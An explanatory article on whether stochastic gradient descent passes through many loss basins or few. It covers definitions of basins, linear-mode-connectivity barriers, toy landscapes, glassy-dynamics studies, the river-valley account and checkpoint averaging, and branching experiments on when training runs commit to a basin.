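# Does stochastic gradient descent pass through many loss basins or few?

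## What counts as a loss basin

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the search for weights that make the network do well on a set of examples. The training loss measures how badly the network does, averaged over those examples, and it falls as the predictions improve. With the examples fixed, the loss depends only on the weights, so one can picture it as a height over a space with one dimension per weight. Researchers call this surface the loss landscape. Intuitions from two dimensions do not always carry over to this space, which has many dimensions even for small networks. ResNet-20, a small image classifier that appears in much of the research on basins, has about 274,000 weights in the version used in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020).

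Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, the direction of steepest increase, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the length of the move. Computing the gradient over all the examples at every step takes a lot of computation, so practitioners estimate it from a small random sample, called a mini-batch. This method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). For instance, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a classifier of handwritten digits on mini-batches of 50 images at a learning rate of 0.05. Different mini-batches give slightly different gradients, so two runs from identical starting weights drift apart. SGD noise is the randomness from the order of the data, the sampling of mini-batches,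 and data augmentation, which is the random cropping or flipping of training images.

Plain gradient descent stops wherever the gradient is zero, which happens at several kinds of point. At a local minimum, no nearby setting of the weights has a lower loss, and at a global minimum, no setting anywhere does. At a saddle point, the surface is level but the loss still falls in some direction. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the curvature around such points. A large positive eigenvalue means the loss rises steeply in that direction, an eigenvalue near zero means the direction is flat, and a negative one means the surface bends downward. A saddle with at least one negative eigenvalue is a strict saddle. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that the known guarantees of escape in reasonable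 time cover only strict saddles. A valley is a long, low region that is steep across its width and flat along its length, and training can travel far along its floor. The Hessian showed this shape around the low-loss solutions of Yang and colleagues' digit classifiers.

A convex loss landscape would have only one basin. Convexity means that on a straight line between any two settings of the weights, the loss never exceeds the weighted average of the losses at the two ends. Every minimum is then global, and all the minima form one connected set. Neural network landscapes are not convex, and *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the older picture of their minima as separate craters. Furman and colleagues proved that in tree tensor networks, a simplified model that composes multilinear maps along a tree, every local minimum of smallest norm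 is global whenever the model can represent its target exactly. This theorem concerns how low the minima are and doesn't establish how many basins they form.

### Four meanings of the word

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) remarked in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* that papers often use "basin" loosely for any area where the loss is relatively low. Researchers also use four more precise definitions, which give different numbers of basins on the same loss surface.

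A **basin of attraction** is the set of all starting points from which noiseless descent ends at the same minimum. *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models* (2023) formally defines the basin of an optimum, for a landscape over training settings instead of weights, as the set of configurations from which local search converges to that optimum. The same definition works for weights, but minima of neural networks often come in connected sets, so one must specify whether the target is a single point or the whole set. To identify the basin that an SGD run occupied at a given moment, Yang and colleagues took a checkpoint from the middle of the run and trained it with gradient descent on the full dataset, which removes the mini-batch noise, until the network settled. They judged whether two endpoints were the same by comparing the sets of test images that the two networks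 misclassified. This is a proxy, since networks in separate basins could in principle make the same mistakes.

A basin can also mean a **connected region below a given loss**, defined without reference to the training dynamics. For a loss level c, the sublevel set contains every setting of the weights whose loss is at most c. Each connected region of this set is one basin, so any two points in it are joined by a path, possibly a winding one, along which the loss never exceeds c. Crisostomi (2026) explains in *Model Merging* that this definition is appealing because a landscape with connected sublevel sets cannot break up into isolated bad valleys. Two trained networks are mode connected if a low-loss path, usually a curved one, joins them.

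Most experiments use a stricter meaning. A **linear basin** is a low-loss region whose trained networks are linearly mode connected, so the loss stays low along the straight line between any two of them. Neyshabur and colleagues required straight lines because earlier work had found curved low-loss paths between every pair of solutions tested, so a definition that allowed curves would put everything in one basin. They formally define a basin as a closed convex set in which the loss deviates from its mean by at most ε on average. Just past the edge, at a distance set by a second parameter δ, the loss must be at least 2ε higher on average. Few experimenters check all of these conditions. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) defines a loss basin simply as a linearly connected, low-loss region, and most of the field uses that working definition.

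The remaining meaning is the **linear basin up to reordering of hidden units**. Hidden units are the interchangeable internal components of a layer, and reordering them moves the network in weight space without changing the function it computes. Under this definition, two networks share a basin if the hidden units of one can be reordered so that loss stays low along the straight line between the networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a weak and a strong version. The weak version allows a different reordering for each pair of networks. The strong version, the only one that resembles the image of many runs in one bowl, gives each network a single reordering that has to work with all the others at once.

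Some definitions combine height with convexity. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) defines a basin as a closed convex set on which every sublevel set is connected and every local minimum is global. This definition suits proofs better than measurements.

### Measuring a barrier

Deciding whether two networks share a linear basin comes down to one number. For networks with weights A and B′, the loss barrier is

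B = max over a of L((1−a)A + aB′) − [L(A) + L(B′)]/2,

where a runs from 0 to 1. The first term is the highest loss on the line between the networks, and the second is the average loss at its ends. Replacing the loss with the share of wrong answers gives the error barrier.

Experimenters evaluate the loss at a grid of points because they can't evaluate it everywhere on the line. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, used 25 equally spaced values of a. Sharma and colleagues also used 25, on 10,000 examples, and averaged over five replicates. Frankle and colleagues used 30. The highest loss on the grid can't exceed the highest loss on the line, so apart from sampling error the measured barrier is a lower bound. In practice the highest point usually lies near the middle of the line, where experimenters can find it with a coarse grid.

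A measured barrier is never exactly zero, so the definition needs a tolerance. Frankle and colleagues counted two networks as linearly connected if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points along the straight line between them. They chose this margin to allow for noise and to match the small rises that others had reported along curved paths. The result can also depend on whether error is measured on training or test data. In their 2020 experiments, some pairs of Inception-v3 networks, which are large image classifiers, met the threshold on test error but not on training error. Kwok and colleagues have since reported the barrier in training loss, because training takes place on that surface. This seems the right choice for questions about where SGD goes.

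The formula can also give a barrier where there is no hill if the two ends have different losses. Suppose A has a loss of 0.1 and B′ a loss of 0.3, and both lie in a convex bowl. The highest point on the line is B′ itself, so the formula returns 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. For this reason, Kiss and colleagues state the definition only for networks of roughly equal loss. Sharma and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the weighted average (1−a)L(A) + aL(B′) at each point of the line, which gives zero for any convex bowl.

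### A ring of minima

A loss with two weights is enough to make the definitions disagree. Take

L(x, y) = (x² + y² − 1)².

The loss is zero wherever x² + y² = 1, so the minima form a circle of radius 1 around the origin. At every point on this circle, the curvature is 8 across the circle and 0 along it, so the minima lie along the floor of a ring-shaped valley. The loss has a peak of height 1 at the origin.

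If basins are defined by height, there is only one. The sublevel set is a band around the circle for any level below 1 and has no hole in the middle from level 1 upward, but it is always connected. One can move along the ring from any minimum to any other while the loss stays at zero.

The answer changes if the path between two minima must be a straight line. The line from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) crosses the peak at the origin, where the loss is 1. The loss at both ends is 0, so the barrier is 1. For two minima separated by an angle φ, the barrier is sin⁴(φ/2), which is 0.25 for 90 degrees and about 0.0045 for 30 degrees. If the tolerance is exactly zero, each minimum is its own linear basin, so there are infinitely many. With a tolerance of 0.01, minima up to about 37 degrees apart count as connected, and it takes at least ten arcs to cover the ring if every pair of minima within an arc must be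 connected.

The gradient at any point lies along the line through that point and the origin, so noiseless descent with small steps moves straight toward or away from the origin. A run that starts at (3, 4) ends at (0.6, 0.8), and so does every other run that starts on the same ray. Each ray has its own minimum, so counting each minimum separately gives infinitely many basins of attraction, while treating the whole ring as the target gives a single basin that covers the plane except for the origin.

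Swapping x and y leaves the loss unchanged, so the ring has a crude version of hidden-unit relabelling. If the two weights belonged to two interchangeable units, (1, 0) and (0, 1) would be the same network under different labels, and swapping one of them would remove the barrier of 0.25 between them. For the pair (1, 0) and (−1, 0), swapping the second point gives (0, −1), which lowers the barrier from 1 to 0.25, still well above the tolerance. Treating swapped points as the same network leaves only half the ring to cover, so the minimum number of arcs falls from ten to five.

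If y is fixed at zero, the loss becomes (x² − 1)², which has two minima, at 1 and −1, with a hill between them. At every loss level below 1, there are two separate regions. Letting y vary opens a path around the hill, so a single extra weight can connect the two regions. Real networks have at least hundreds of thousands more weights, which makes it less surprising that curved low-loss paths are easy to find, although this is an intuition, not a proof.

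### What a zero barrier does not establish

If two networks lie in the same convex region of the loss landscape, the definition of convexity implies that the barrier between them is zero, provided that their losses are equal or the barrier is measured relative to the weighted average of their losses. A clearly positive barrier therefore rules out a shared convex region. However, a zero barrier does not prove that two networks share one, and Kwok and colleagues state that they need extra assumptions to treat networks with zero barrier as members of the same basin.

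The barrier can be zero even when the line crosses a hill. Suppose the loss starts at 1, drops to 0, rises to 0.3 in the middle, drops to 0 again and returns to 1. The highest point equals the average of the ends, so the barrier is zero despite the hill between the two dips. To catch such cases, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, proposed the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any sub-segment of the line. Kiss and colleagues found a similar but much smaller effect when they interpolated between pairs of wide ResNet-20 networks after relabelling their units to match. A tenth of the way along, test accuracy was on average 0.18 percentage points above that of the nearer end, then fell towards the middle. This result concerns test accuracy, so it proves nothing about the training loss, but it shows that one number per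 line discards part of the shape.

Loss can be low along the straight lines between three networks but higher inside the triangle they form. Juneja and colleagues therefore define an ε-convex basin as a set in which the loss at any weighted average of any number of points exceeds the same weighted average of their losses by at most ε. In their 2022 experiments on fine-tuned language models, the loss still rose slightly in the centre of planes through three models from the same cluster. Sharma and colleagues add that a set of networks with low loss on the lines between all its members need not be convex, because there may be a barrier between points in the middle of two different lines.

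Linear connection is also not transitive. On the ring, with a tolerance of 0.01, the minimum at 0 degrees is connected to the one at 30 degrees, and the one at 30 degrees to the one at 60. But the barrier between 0 and 60 degrees is 0.0625, about six times the tolerance. A stricter tolerance does not always fix this. In a flat L-shaped valley, the straight line from the corner to either end is level, but the line between the two ends crosses the wall. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the term "linearly connected mode" makes sense only if connection is transitive, because modes have to sort networks into groups that don't overlap. Dividing the ring into arcs whose minima are all connected to one another takes at least ten arcs, but the landscape does not determine where one arc ends and the next begins.

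Transitivity may hold well enough among real networks, but this has to be tested. *Mode Combinability* (2023) reports that, in tests with very wide networks, two networks that had each been relabelled to match a third also had a low-loss line between them. In later work, Crisostomi cautions that matching networks in pairs does not guarantee consistency across a larger set, so his algorithm matches the whole set at once.

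### Three questions under one heading

"Many basins or few?" runs together three questions, and an answer to one settles little about the others.

Counting the basins a single run visits requires checkpoints saved during training, because the finished network does not record the route. A noisy run that drifts halfway round the ring passes through several linear basins without crossing a loss barrier, and it stays within one connected region the whole time. Low loss throughout training is therefore compatible with passing through many basins or few.

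Evidence on how many basins separate runs can end in comes from comparing pairs of finished networks. Some pairs start from different random weights. Others come from branching experiments, which copy a partly trained network and finish training the copies under different noise. The number of basins where separate runs end can differ from the number one run passes through, since a hundred runs might end in a hundred different basins even if each stays in one basin from its first steps.

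The number of basins depends on whether networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units are counted separately. A single layer of 64 hidden units has 64! orderings, roughly 10^89. Even if every run learned the same function in the same way, the finished networks would be scattered among an astronomical number of reordered copies, so a count that ignored this symmetry would mostly count different orderings of the same network. Treating the copies as one basin greatly changes the count across separate runs, but has much less effect on the count within a single run. Each unit keeps its label as the weights change during a run, so a barrier between two checkpoints does not by itself mean that units have swapped places.

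## Barriers met along a single training run

Each update in a training run moves the weights a short distance in a straight line, so one can look for barriers by measuring the loss along that line. Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018) did this for several image classifiers in *A Walk with SGD*. They computed the loss at ten evenly spaced points on the line between the weights just before and just after an update. To see the actual landscape, they computed these losses on the full training set rather than on the mini-batch that produced the update. They counted a barrier whenever some point on the line had a higher loss than both ends.

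The table gives their counts for single epochs, or passes through the training data, of 450 updates each. VGG-11 and ResNet-56 were trained to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The multilayer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers, was trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST for only 40 epochs.

| Network | Epoch 1 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 25 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
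| VGG-11 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| ResNet-56 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 23 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0 | 3 | 5 | – |

Even in the worst of these epochs, only 23 of 450 updates (about 5%) crossed a barrier. Xing and colleagues also checked each of the first 40 epochs of VGG-11's training and found no barriers in most of them. The few barriers that appeared were much lower than the training loss at the same point in the run. This is evidence against the popular view that SGD repeatedly climbs out of one local minimum and drops into the next.

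### Bouncing between valley walls

On most updates, the loss along the line between the old and new parameters first fell and then rose, as happens when a step overshoots the floor of a valley. Suppose the loss across a valley is ½hx², where h is the curvature and x is the distance from the floor. An update at learning rate η moves x to (1 − ηh)x. If η is 0.1 and h is 15, the update moves x to −0.5x, which is on the opposite side of the valley at a quarter of the previous loss. In a flatter direction with h = 1, the same learning rate gives 0.9x, so the run approaches the floor slowly from one side.

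The gradients fitted this account. When Xing and colleagues trained VGG-11 on the full dataset at every step, after about 20 steps successive gradients pointed in almost opposite directions. With mini-batches, successive gradients opposed each other less strongly, and after 40 steps the weights were a distance of about 1.7 from their starting values, compared with 1.4 for full-dataset training.

They took the lowest point on each line as an estimate of the valley floor, and defined the height of the run above it as

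H = [L(θₜ) + L(θₜ₊₁)]/2 − (lowest loss on the line),

where θₜ and θₜ₊₁ are the weights before and after the update. For VGG-11 at a learning rate of 0.1, H averaged 0.0625 in the first epoch and 0.0025 in the hundredth. Halving the learning rate reduced the first-epoch average to 0.0102. The estimated floor fell smoothly under full-dataset training but went up and down under SGD. Xing and colleagues concluded that the floor itself has barriers, and that SGD avoids them by travelling above them.

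The floor may not be uneven. The lowest point on a line is the floor only in the direction of that step. The run may be high on the walls in many other directions, and mini-batch noise constantly changes those heights, so the estimated height of the floor could fluctuate even if the floor were smooth. Xing and colleagues expected runs with small learning rates to meet the barriers and cross them, but found that they didn't. They suggested that such runs find other directions in which to descend, but a smooth floor would explain the result equally well.

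The barrier count used by Xing and colleagues can also miss a change of basin. The loss (x² − 1)² from the previous section has a hill between its minima at −1 and 1. At x = −1.5 the gradient is −7.5, so a step with a learning rate of 0.4 lands at x = 1.5. The loss is about 1.56 at both ends and never higher in between. By their criterion this step crosses no barrier, although it carries the run from one side of the hill to the other. A low count therefore rules out climbing over barriers from below, but a run whose loss is still above the hill between two basins can move from one to the other without adding to the count.

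### Lines over longer stretches

Measuring the loss along a straight line between distant points of a run gives a different kind of evidence. In *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) interpolated from the starting weights to the trained weights of networks that classified MNIST digits. They found no significant obstacles, and the loss fell along the line in a roughly convex curve. They inferred that these tasks are relatively easy to optimise.

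Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, repeated the experiment with larger networks. He confirmed the earlier result on MNIST. For VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the loss stayed close to its initial value along most of the line and dropped only near the end. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, 100 evenly spaced points were too few to detect any drop before the final weights.

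Frankle then moved the start of the line forward, interpolating from the weights at step t of training to the final weights. For VGG-16 and ResNet-20, barriers appeared from about step 16 of 62,560. They were gone after step 8,000 for VGG-16 (about 13% of the way through training) and after step 2,000 for ResNet-20 (about 3%). For ResNet-50, they appeared from about step 256 of 112,590 and were gone only after step 50,000 (44%). He measured loss and error only on test images, because evaluating the whole ImageNet training set at every point would have taken too much computation. Barriers in training loss could therefore appear and disappear at different steps.

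These results suggest that the loss falls smoothly along the line from the starting weights because of where that line starts. An untrained network has such a high loss that almost any movement towards a trained one can lower it. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, found direct support for this on MNIST, where the test loss also fell steadily when they interpolated to the trained weights from random weights unrelated to the run. A smooth fall in loss along the line from start to finish is therefore weak evidence about the route a particular run took.

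Vlaar and Frankle also tested whether the shape of the loss along the line predicts how well training goes. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they varied weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training. With little or none, some runs had barriers and others did not. With a moderate amount, the loss fell steadily. With a larger amount, the loss had a long plateau and dropped suddenly at the end, and test accuracy was the highest of all the settings. Distance travelled didn't explain the shapes either. The loss fell steadily along the line at fixed learning rates of 0.1 and 0.001, but not at the intermediate rate of 0.01, which produced the most accurate network.

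In another experiment, they started training from the weights at the top of a barrier. The new run learned faster than the original and reached a higher test accuracy, and there was no barrier on the line between its starting and final weights. SGD evidently doesn't get stuck at the peak of a barrier. The loss there is high only compared with the ends of one line, and it falls in other directions.

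### A straight line is not the route

Xing and colleagues found almost no barriers under individual steps, while Frankle found them between early checkpoints and the final weights. The two findings are compatible if the run follows a curved valley. To see how, tilt the ring of minima from the previous section by adding a gentle slope:

L(x, y) = (x² + y² − 1)² + 0.1(1 − x).

Noiseless descent with small steps, started at (0, 1), where the loss is 0.1, follows the ring to a point close to (1, 0), where the loss is close to 0. The loss falls throughout the run. The straight line between the two points crosses the inside of the ring, and at its midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), the loss is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, three times the loss at the start. An experimenter who saved only the two endpoints would therefore find a clear barrier between them, although the run never crossed it.

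A barrier between two checkpoints puts them in different linear basins only if both have low loss. At step 16 a network has learned very little and its loss is still high, so Frankle's earliest barriers should not count as evidence that the run left one basin for another. Later barriers are better evidence of a change, but they cannot show how many basins the run passed through, because they were all measured along lines to the same endpoint. Weights from steps 500 and 1,000, for example, might both have a barrier to the final weights but none to each other.

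Once the barriers disappear, the straight line from each later checkpoint to the final weights crosses none. For ResNet-20, this holds for the last 97% or so of training. It doesn't show whether different SGD noise would have led the network to the same basin, which branching experiments test.

### Tests from the physics of glass

Physicists have looked for trapping in training runs without measuring the loss along straight lines through weight space. Certain materials become glassy when they cool quickly, meaning that their particles get stuck for long periods in disordered arrangements at local minima of the energy. In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018) treated the training loss as an energy and the weights as particle positions, and asked whether SGD from random weights behaves like such a material after sudden cooling.

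Their main tool was the mean-square displacement between two times,

Δ(t_w, t_w + t) = (1/M) Σᵢ [wᵢ(t_w) − wᵢ(t_w + t)]²,

where M is the number of weights, t_w is the time since training began and t is the further time that passes before the second measurement. In a steady state, Δ depends on t alone. In many glassy systems it also depends on t_w, because the older the system is, the longer it takes to move a given distance. Physicists call this ageing. Trapping leaves a separate mark on the curve: Δ rises while the system moves around inside a minimum, levels off while it remains there, and rises again when it escapes.

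Baity-Jesi and colleagues measured Δ in four networks, ranging from one with a single wide hidden layer to ResNet-18. The loss stayed roughly constant at first, then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, and finally approached zero. The networks aged while the loss was falling. After that, the curves for different values of t_w roughly coincided when scaled by the strength of the gradient noise. The weights were then diffusing, or wandering at random, near the bottom of the landscape. ResNet-18's run was too short to reach this last stage fully.

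Ageing alone is not evidence of barriers. Baity-Jesi and colleagues compared the networks with the p-spin model, a standard mathematical model of a glass. On accessible timescales, that model ages because it runs out of downhill directions and moves along nearly flat ones. The researchers gave several reasons to think that flat directions also slowed the networks. The networks reached the bottom of their landscape within an ordinary run, whereas a p-spin model with a similar number of variables would need exponentially long. Their displacement curves lacked the plateau that trapping produces. The network with one wide hidden layer aged like the others, even though theory predicts that such a network has no barriers if the layer is wide enough.

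When Baity-Jesi and colleagues cut that network down to 10 hidden units, the loss on CIFAR-10 now levelled off well above zero, and the displacement curves looked like those of a glass, with signs of trapping in poor local minima. They conjectured that a sharp transition separates under-parametrised networks, which have too few weights to fit their training data, from over-parametrised ones, which have more than enough. Under-parametrised networks would have rough loss landscapes, while over-parametrised ones would have many flat directions.

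Kerr Winter and Janssen (2025), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, compared neural networks with glasses, using about ten thousand networks of 4,830 to 34,522 weights. After an initial period of SGD, they switched to full-dataset gradients with artificial random noise, whose strength they could set like a temperature. If networks behaved like glasses, the time they take to move away from their current weights should grow without limit at some temperature above zero. Kerr Winter and Janssen saw neither this divergence nor the trapping and escape that physicists call caging. Some displacement curves had a small plateau, but it remained at zero temperature, so noise pushing networks over barriers could not have caused it.

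Kerr Winter and Janssen did find ageing at low temperatures in under-parametrised networks and in networks with a weight penalty, but not in over-parametrised ones. This is consistent with the 2018 result, in which ageing in over-parametrised networks had also stopped by the last stage of training. Kerr Winter and Janssen began measuring after 20,000 steps, when their over-parametrised networks were already on flat regions with almost no loss. The two studies differ more on small networks, since the later one found no caging even in the under-parametrised case. Kerr Winter and Janssen suggest that the basins of neural networks are irregular, much longer in some directions than in others, and so have no typical size or escape time that would show up as a plateau.

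This evidence is indirect, because displacement measures how far the weights move, not how the loss changes along the way. The later networks were also small by current standards, and the artificial noise differs from SGD noise. Still, if a run had repeatedly fallen into separate minima and climbed out, these measurements should have shown signs of it, and they showed none in the over-parametrised networks. The weights could still have drifted through several linear basins along a flat floor, as on the ring.

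### Plateaus without a change of basin

A run that passes close to several saddle points inside one basin of attraction can produce a loss curve with long flat stretches and sudden drops, so such a curve does not establish that the run moved from one basin to another. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes this pattern, known as saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in networks that start from very small weights. Each saddle corresponds to a simple function, and the network becomes more complex as it moves to the next. Researchers have proved that this happens in certain linear networks and in two-layer nonlinear networks with particular training data. Proving this for the whole course of training, especially in deeper networks, remains an open problem.

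A model with four weights shows how it works. Let the products u₁v₁ and u₂v₂ learn the targets 4 and 1, with loss

L = ½(4 − u₁v₁)² + ½(1 − u₂v₂)².

All four weights start at 0.01 and follow the gradient downhill in continuous time. The origin is a saddle, and near it each pair of weights grows exponentially at a rate equal to its target. The first product therefore grows much faster and reaches half its target at time 1.3, while the second reaches half its target at time 4.6. The loss starts at about 8.5, drops to about 0.5 when the network has learned the first target, and stays near that level until about time 3. During this plateau the weights (u₁, v₁, u₂, v₂) are close to another saddle at (2, 2, 0, 0). The second pair then grows and the loss falls to zero.

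The run has passed two saddles, and the loss has never risen. Without noise, the run has also stayed in one basin of attraction, since every point on its path leads to the same endpoint. This holds for any noiseless descent with sufficiently small steps, however many plateaus the loss curve has. But a small disturbance near a saddle can change where the run ends. If the second pair of weights were −0.01 instead of 0.01, the run would pass the same two saddles but end with u₂ and v₂ both negative, in a separate connected set of minima.

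*Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) reports a similar course in a very small nonlinear network trained on 100 examples. Gradient descent first approached a region that produced a plateau, then spent a long time near weights that were close to optimal for new data, and finally left for a solution that overfitted the training examples. All the trajectories converged to this same solution. When the data contained noise, the training error was flat near the near-optimal weights, so this stage could easily be mistaken for the end of training. *On Multi-Stage Loss Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2024) had earlier derived a second plateau that lasts much longer than the stages before it, and argued heuristically that the weights eventually leave it.

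### The river-valley account

Research on language models has since returned to the picture of a run bouncing between valley walls. Developers often pretrain these models with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate stays constant for most of the run after a short warm-up and then drops quickly. The loss stays relatively high during the stable phase and falls sharply during the decay. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, proposed that the landscape resembles a steep valley with a river along its floor. A high learning rate makes the weights swing widely between the hillsides but also carries them quickly downstream. Lowering it lets them settle towards the river, which reveals progress that the swings had hidden.

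In the river-valley account, the river is a curve on which the gradient points along the flattest direction of the Hessian. The loss then has two parts, the loss on the river at the current point along its course and the extra loss from the weights being above the river. The sharp fall in loss during learning rate decay comes mostly from the second part. On this account, the network was already above the same valley before the drop and has not found a new basin.

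To check this, Wen and colleagues interpolated between checkpoints of language models. Between two checkpoints from the stable phase, the loss along the line was convex and valley-shaped, as expected if the ends were on the hillsides and the middle was nearer the river. Between two checkpoints from the decay phase, the loss fell smoothly from the earlier to the later one. Neither line had a barrier. Xing and colleagues had already seen the valley shape between consecutive updates, and Wen and colleagues showed that it also appears between checkpoints. The river valley remains a conjecture about real landscapes, however. The theorems assume a one-dimensional river that turns slowly, and a river that turned enough over a long run would produce barriers between distant checkpoints, as the tilted ring does.

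### Averaging checkpoints

Developers of language models now routinely average the weights of checkpoints from one pretraining run, and the loss of the average is a test for barriers between them. If the checkpoints lie in a common convex region, the loss of their average cannot exceed the average of their losses. If a barrier separates them, the average may lie on the barrier, where the loss is higher. For instance, averaging the minima of (x² − 1)², at −1 and 1, gives 0, the local maximum between them.

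Sandler, Zhmoginov and colleagues (2023), in *Training trajectories, mini-batch losses and the curious role of the learning rate*, explained why an average can be better than every checkpoint in it. In their model of a single bowl, SGD at a constant learning rate η doesn't settle at the minimum but keeps circling it at a distance R proportional to √η. Two checkpoints a long way apart in training lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the minimum, so the squared distance of their average is

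(R² + R²)/4 = R²/2.

In a quadratic bowl that is equally steep in every direction, this halves the excess loss, just as halving the learning rate would. They tested the predictions on ResNet-34 with ImageNet. In one experiment, they trained briefly on the same fixed mini-batch from the weights at steps 75,000 and 85,000 of a 100,000-step run. Interpolation showed that both branches stayed in one basin.

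The link with the learning rate also follows from simple arithmetic. If a run makes successive changes d₁ and d₂, giving checkpoints θ, θ + d₁ and θ + d₁ + d₂, their average is θ + ⅔d₁ + ⅓d₂, so later changes count for less, as they would under a falling learning rate. *QAM* (2026) credits Tian and colleagues with an exact version of this correspondence for the stable phase of language-model pretraining. Averaging and a real decay need not give the same network, because averaging only reweights changes the run has already made, whereas decay computes new gradients at each step.

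*Extra-Merge* (2026) found that averaging language-model checkpoints with equal weights gave a lower and more stable validation loss (the loss on text held out from training) than using exponentially declining weights. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports on a language model trained on 25 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). During the stable phase, averaging recent checkpoints raised its mean accuracy on 12 benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points. The gain shrank as the learning rate fell, and by the end the averaged and ordinary checkpoints performed almost equally well. The river-valley account predicts this, since learning-rate decay and averaging remove the same oscillations. The developers still chose a merge of checkpoints from a 500-billion-token window, 2% of the run, as their final base model.

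Other teams have averaged checkpoints over shorter stretches of training. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a base model made by averaging the last six checkpoints, spaced about 1.6 billion tokens apart. It was consistently stronger than any one of the six. *MaP* (2025) found that averaging 4 to 8 checkpoints spaced 12.5 billion tokens apart made benchmark scores much steadier over the course of a run. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) notes that checkpoints from one continuous run share most of their history, so their changes are strongly correlated. That averaging works for these checkpoints is therefore no reason to expect it to work for models trained separately.

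Averaging checkpoints from a single run does not always bring a clear improvement. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compared 22 averages of late checkpoints with the checkpoint that would otherwise have been released, and found trade-offs rather than a decisive gain in capability. This could have happened without barriers between the checkpoints. Many of them came from the annealing stage, when the falling learning rate leaves less oscillation for averaging to remove. An average over a long window can also do worse because it includes earlier weights, whose loss would be higher even without the oscillation.

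Benchmark accuracy is also a coarse substitute for the training loss, and an average tests only one point among the checkpoints. Vlaar and Frankle noted in 2021 that language models seemed to need adaptive methods such as Adam, which scales the step separately for each weight, so results from pretraining may not carry over exactly to plain SGD. Despite these limits, successful averages are good evidence that neighbouring checkpoints late in a run lie in one linear basin. They are much weaker evidence about checkpoints from opposite ends of the run, because even the 500-billion-token window covers only 2% of the Nemotron run.

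## When a run becomes committed to a basin

Frankle and colleagues used branching experiments to find out whether different SGD noise would have led a run to the same basin. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different data orders and augmentation. They called the network stable at step k if the error barrier between the finished networks was below their tolerance of 2 percentage points. They repeated this for many values of k, averaging each measurement over three sets of starting weights with three data orders each.

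At k = 0, the copies share only their starting weights. In these 2020 experiments, only LeNet, a small network trained on MNIST, was stable from that point, with error rising by less than a percentage point along the line. For all the other networks, error along the line rose to the level of random guessing. Identical starting weights therefore did not determine the basin, except in the smallest case. The table shows when each network became stable, judged by test error.

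| Network | Dataset | Onset of stability | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

Measuring the barrier in training error gave the same onset for the three smaller networks. For the two ImageNet networks, the barrier was slightly higher in training error at every k. By this measure, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any step that Frankle and colleagues tested. SGD descends the training loss, so the ImageNet figures in the table probably put the commitment too early. The barrier also shrinks gradually as k increases, so a tolerance stricter than 2 points would make every onset later.

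The barrier between two copies of a network depends on the network's state at step k, when the copies are made, and not on how much training remains. Copies made later have fewer steps in which to drift apart, which might explain the lower barriers between them. To test this, Frankle and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-20 and VGG-16, giving every pair of copies a full-length training run from step k and restarting the learning rate schedule. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

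Stability also mattered for pruning, the removal of weights from a network. One method trains a network, deletes the smallest weights, resets the rest to their values at an earlier step and trains again. When Frankle and colleagues reset a heavily pruned ResNet-20 to its starting weights and retrained it, its accuracy was 3.2 percentage points below the full network's. With a lower learning rate and a long warm-up, the gap was 0.1 points. The heavily pruned networks matched the full ones only when they were stable to SGD noise. Resetting them to weights from early in training, rather than to the starting weights, made them both stable and accurate.

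### An open destination

Early instability shows that the destination is still open at step k. It does not show that the run has entered one basin and left it for another. A loss with two weights illustrates the difference:

L(x, y) = (x² − 1)² + y².

The minima are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the barrier between them is 1. A ridge runs along the line x = 0 and slopes down to a saddle at the origin. Noiseless descent from (0.01, 2), where the loss is about 5, ends at (1, 0), while descent from (−0.01, 2) ends at (−1, 0). A branching experiment would find a clear barrier between these endpoints, although the loss never rose in either run and neither run visited any other low-loss region. By the time the first run reaches x = 0.5, its loss is about 0.63, and a shift of 0.02 no longer changes where it ends.

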